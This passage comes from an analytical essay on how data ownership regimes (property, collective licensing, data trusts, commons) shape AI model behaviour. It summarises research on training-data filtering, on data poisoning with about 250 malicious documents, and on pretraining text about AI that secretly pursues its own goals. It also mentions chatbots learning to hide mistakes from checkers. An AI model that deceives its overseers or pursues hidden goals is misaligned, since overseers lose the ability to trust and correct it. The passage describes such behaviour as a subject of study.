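Perry and colleagues list withdrawal after training as an open problem and ask what anyone could honestly promise an artist. A detachable module is one possible answer. The trustees for the 3,000 food writers in the earlier example could insist on one, collect withdrawal requests, and have the module retrained once a year without the work of members who want to leave. But at 40 essays each, the writers would have only 180 million tokens, less than 1% of what a FlexOlmo module trained on, so they would probably have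 to share a module with other trusts and agree on a date for retraining it. A collecting society could negotiate the same terms, but its members might prefer a higher fee to a right of withdrawal that few of them would use.

A commons often gives contributors less power to withdraw than a paid licence does. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so an author can stop offering a work under one, but people who already have the work can keep using it under those terms. A community that sets its own terms could require users to delete withdrawn items and train future models only on the latest version of the dataset. It would still need a way to check whether they complied.

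### Copies nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once, because users receive only the model's answers. Users of an open-weight model download the weights, which work without any connection to the developer. They can copy the weights, rename them, merge them with other models or train them further. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

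A court order does not solve this, because it generally binds only the parties to the case, not thousands of strangers in other countries. Rite Aid could tell third parties to delete its customers' images because it knew which companies had them. Nobody keeps a list of everyone who has a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which stayed available elsewhere after it disappeared from Hugging Face. It is also unclear what a deletion order would require of a company that had already released its model. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) says it is unknown how the FTC would treat such a company.

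FlexOlmo has the same limit. Its weights are public, so anyone who has downloaded the full set can keep using a module after its owner withdraws. The design guarantees removal only if the operator controls every copy or the users cooperate.

If an open-weight model makes false claims about Holmen, anyone with enough skill can train a corrected version without asking its developer, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model. People can also remove an open-weight model's safety measures without asking.

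### Faults that nobody's data caused

A chatbot might encourage users who describe delusions, or learn to hide its mistakes from the people who check its work. Such a tendency may come from millions of conversations and ratings, combined with how the developer rewarded the model. Bogen and colleagues explain that removal works on particular pieces of data, not on a general pattern learned from many of them. Deleting one person's contribution would therefore leave the tendency almost unchanged.

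The rights described above do not fit this case well. A copyright owner has to show infringement, and the GDPR's rights to correction and erasure concern a person's own data. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive products even when the training data was lawful, but most of its orders to delete models have involved data that companies obtained or used improperly.

Someone harmed by the chatbot could sue for damages. To have standing in a US federal court, they would have to show a concrete injury that the company caused and that the court could remedy. A researcher who discovered the fault before it hurt anyone would usually lack standing. *The Law of Stop* finds that the law has two instruments against a capability that already exists, destroying the model or forbidding its use. Further training or a filter would often be a more proportionate remedy for a fault like this one, but only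 someone who controls the model can carry it out.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to filling this gap. If the European Commission has serious, substantiated concerns that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not have to identify the data responsible. A panel of independent experts can alert it to such a risk, and companies that build on the model can complain if the developer breaks the rules, but the Commission decides whether to act.

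A data trust could obtain a similar power by contract. Its licence could name tests that the finished model must pass and require the developer to fix any failure or lose access to future data. The trustees would not have to prove whose data had caused a fault, or that the fault had already injured anyone. However, they would need enough bargaining power to get such terms, and access to each new version before its release. If the developer had already published the weights, the Commission and the trustees could still demand a better version, but they could not retrieve the old one from the people who had downloaded it.

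## How would each arrangement change the way models behave?

A legal arrangement can change a model's behaviour by changing its training data or who judges its answers. Researchers have run experiments on both, but no published experiment compares models trained under the four arrangements.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a developer can keep a model from learning about biological weapons by removing the relevant text before training. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list the team drew up. This cut about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9% in a shorter final stage.

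The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of biology related to such weapons when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. The team then tried to teach them the missing material with 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards came from post-training.

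Filtering training data did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt. It also seems to keep models from learning facts but not from developing tendencies such as abusiveness. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the results differ because a model can learn precise scientific facts from only a few documents but needs no special knowledge to be abusive.

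### Changing how the data portrays AI

Web text contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to act like those systems. They trained four models, again with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

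The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it pursue either the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. The synthetic documents had described situations similar to some of the scenarios.

| Training data | Misaligned choices where documents covered similar scenarios | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
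|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When the team also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. The model that had read about well-behaved AI also scored about four percentage points lower on general tests. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a weak test of what a more capable model would do if it could take actions.

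Adding text worked much better than removing it. If every novelist who had written about a murderous computer withdrew the book, the effect would probably be smaller than that of adding new text. This reduces authors' influence, because a developer can generate the added text with another model, as Tice's team did, without asking anyone who writes about AI. The team got most of the benefit by adding 500 million synthetic tokens at the very end of pre-training.

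### A few hundred harmful documents

A small amount of text can also damage a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 malicious documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to a similar degree, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Frontier models are larger, so the result may not hold for them. If it does, a bigger dataset offers little protection, and it matters who can add documents and whether anyone checks them. The baker has written 40 essays, so seven people with that many each could supply the 250 documents.

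### Does propaganda gain weight when publishers withdraw?

Governments can influence models without meaning to, by publishing a lot of free text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open dataset built from Common Crawl, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese section, shared long passages with such text, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of the text.

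The team trained Llama 2 13B further on news articles that the state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. Other state-controlled news had a weaker effect. The original model said China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it denied this.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there, models tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free. These comparisons cannot prove the cause, because the companies do not disclose their training data,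 but the Llama experiment makes state media a plausible cause.

Many reliable publishers are blocking AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual accuracy blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share was 9.1%. Both studies use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so they would share any errors in those ratings.

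In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted the pages in web crawls that came from public and state media, including both independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose editorial line a government controls. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English-language pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise that began in 2024 to publishers opting out, because pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed much less.

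The 93% figure is less alarming than it sounds because public and state media together made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. Some of the change comes from the labels, since Li's team applied 2025 ratings to every year. Those ratings class the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled, while earlier ratings classed it as independent. With 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

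When reliable publishers withdraw, propaganda makes up a larger share of the remaining news, but it is still a tiny part of the English data. It matters more in some smaller languages. Public and state media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. By one measure, English web text has improved slightly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share with high educational quality rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The opt-out experiments described earlier tested knowledge and reasoning, not political slant, so any effect of these withdrawals on models' political answers is an inference.

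A developer can try to correct the balance of views in its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one team filtered out Russian state propaganda. The team argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, such as LGBT rights, so Russian web text about those subjects mostly reflects the state's position. The argument is reasonable, but the team made this political judgement on its own.

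### Whose judgements shape a model's values?

A model learns which kinds of response to give mainly from people's ratings and sample answers. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used such data from about 40 contractors to train a model with 1.3 billion weights. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so another 40 people might have produced a somewhat different model.

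Human feedback can also shift the opinions a model expresses. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with American opinion polls. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people than models trained without it did.

Developers normally control the ratings and feedback used to train their models. Raters typically sign contracts that give the client all rights in their work, and users accept terms that let the company use their feedback. A click to choose one answer over another is probably too slight for copyright anyway. Developers can also keep the ratings secret, along with the written instructions on what raters should prefer.

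Developers can also replace some human feedback with feedback from a model. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which model feedback made an assistant both more helpful and less harmful than human feedback alone did. In that method, a model rates answers according to written principles, so whoever writes the principles has much of the influence that human raters used to have.

Members of the public have helped write such principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Roughly half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well at language and mathematics. The exercise did not transfer any power to the public, because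 Anthropic ran the training and decided what to do with the results. The company later added one principle based on the project, about disability rights, when it trained Claude 3.

Open collections of feedback let outsiders study these choices, but they don't necessarily represent the public. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, a 2023 dataset of conversations and ratings in 35 languages. In a survey of contributors, nearly nine out of ten respondents were men, and the median age was 26. For PRISM, released in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded their ratings of 21 models. The models' ranking depended on whose ratings the researchers counted.

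PRISM also shows how hard it is to say who owns feedback. Anyone may reuse what the participants wrote, even commercially. But a rating is of little use without the answer it refers to, and the models' answers are subject to a noncommercial licence and the model developers' terms.

### What the four arrangements would change

These conclusions are inferences from the experiments above and from the powers each arrangement would create.

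| | Who could exclude hazardous material? | Who could insist on inclusion? | Whose preferences would count? | Could safety researchers get the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The developer, and owners for their own works | Nobody | Those of the developer and its paid raters | If they can pay or rely on an exception |
| Collective licensing | Mainly the developer | Nobody, unless the licence requires it | Much the same | Possibly, under a research licence |
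| Data trust | The trustees, for the data they hold | The trustees, by contract | Those of the people the trustees choose to consult | Yes, if the trustees approve |
| Commons | The members, for their own collection | The members, for their own collection | Those of active members | Usually |

*Property rights* let owners remove works, but owners have little reason to remove the most dangerous ones. The publisher of a virology journal would normally consider the fee rather than what a model might do with the articles. The pattern of crawler blocking suggests that owners with a stronger right to refuse would withdraw reliable news more often than propaganda, since a state that wants foreign readers also wants its articles in the training data. An author willing to license her work also cannot make a developer use it.

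Private deals can also make models harder for outsiders to study. The Wall Street Journal, The Times and Le Monde let in OpenAI's crawlers while blocking other popular AI crawlers, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. A safety researcher studying how those newspapers affect a model might have to negotiate with each of them. EU law helps universities because rightsholders cannot opt out of its text and data mining exception for scientific research, but the exception covers only works the researchers can already lawfully access.

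*Collective licensing* could keep more of the reliable publishers in the data by paying them. A statutory licence would keep the most, because no newspaper could refuse, but it would only permit developers to use articles, not require them to. It would also presumably cover state news agencies, and if it paid by length or number of works, it would pay the most to the governments that publish most. A collecting society could refuse to represent these agencies, but it would then be making political judgements that it isn't particularly qualified to make. Collecting societies also don't represent the people who rate answers, so a licence for published works would leave the model's values to the developer.

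A *data trust* could shape behaviour more, because its trustees can attach conditions to a whole collection. They could remove text on hazardous biology, require developers to keep a minimum share of text in a language with few speakers, and pay a representative sample of the public to rate answers. Their contract would also have to cover the synthetic text that developers add, since a small amount can greatly change a model's choices.

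Trustees' duty to contributors might also conflict with public safety. If a trust for biologists earned most of its income from papers on dangerous viruses, its members could lose money when the trustees withheld those papers. A public trust would avoid that conflict but be more exposed to political pressure. Chan and colleagues aim their restrictions mainly at commercial developers, so a trust like theirs could still give researchers access, including supervised access to hazardous text.

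In a *commons*, the members would make these decisions. A community could add good text in its own language, where a modest amount can make a difference, but it could not keep hazardous papers out of a model whose developer finds them elsewhere. A commons also has to check any contributions it accepts from strangers, because a poisoning attack may need so few documents.

Safety research depends heavily on open data. Tice and colleagues write that their study would not have been possible without the data and software released by EleutherAI, the Allen Institute and others. The study also used 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, following the recipe for Olmo 3. *Deep Ignorance* notes that several frontier developers, by contrast, mention filtering harmful material out of pre-training data but give no precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result. Outsiders therefore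 cannot tell whether the method works as well in frontier models as it did in much smaller ones.

Complete openness, however, suits hazardous text poorly. *Deep Ignorance* released its models and code but not the documents its filter had removed, because a ready-made collection of them would help anyone trying to restore the missing knowledge. Researchers must apply for access to the biology papers used in its attacks. A commons with membership rules can handle this material better than a dataset that anyone can download.

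### The case that post-training matters more

Many model developers would say that this overstates the importance of data ownership. A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions, and can block dangerous answers with a filter. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic. Authors, licensing bodies and trustees could not have prevented that by withholding text.

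The alignment pretraining study offers some support for this view. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model before post-training, but fewer afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. They did not test the longer, more targeted post-training that frontier developers use, which might have removed more of the differences between the models.

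But the same study found that models trained on text about well-behaved AI kept a large advantage after identical post-training, and *Deep Ignorance* found that removing knowledge from the pre-training data lasted much better than suppressing it later. For a closed frontier model, post-training and deployment rules probably matter more to what users see from day to day. Pre-training data matters more once a model's weights are public and anyone can retrain it. It also matters for faults that a developer does not know to look for, such as a political slant in a language that none of its staff can read.

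Even if ratings and sample answers shape a model's values more than any other data, legal control of data still matters, because they are training data too. In that case, an arrangement that covered only books, news and web pages would leave out the most influential data.
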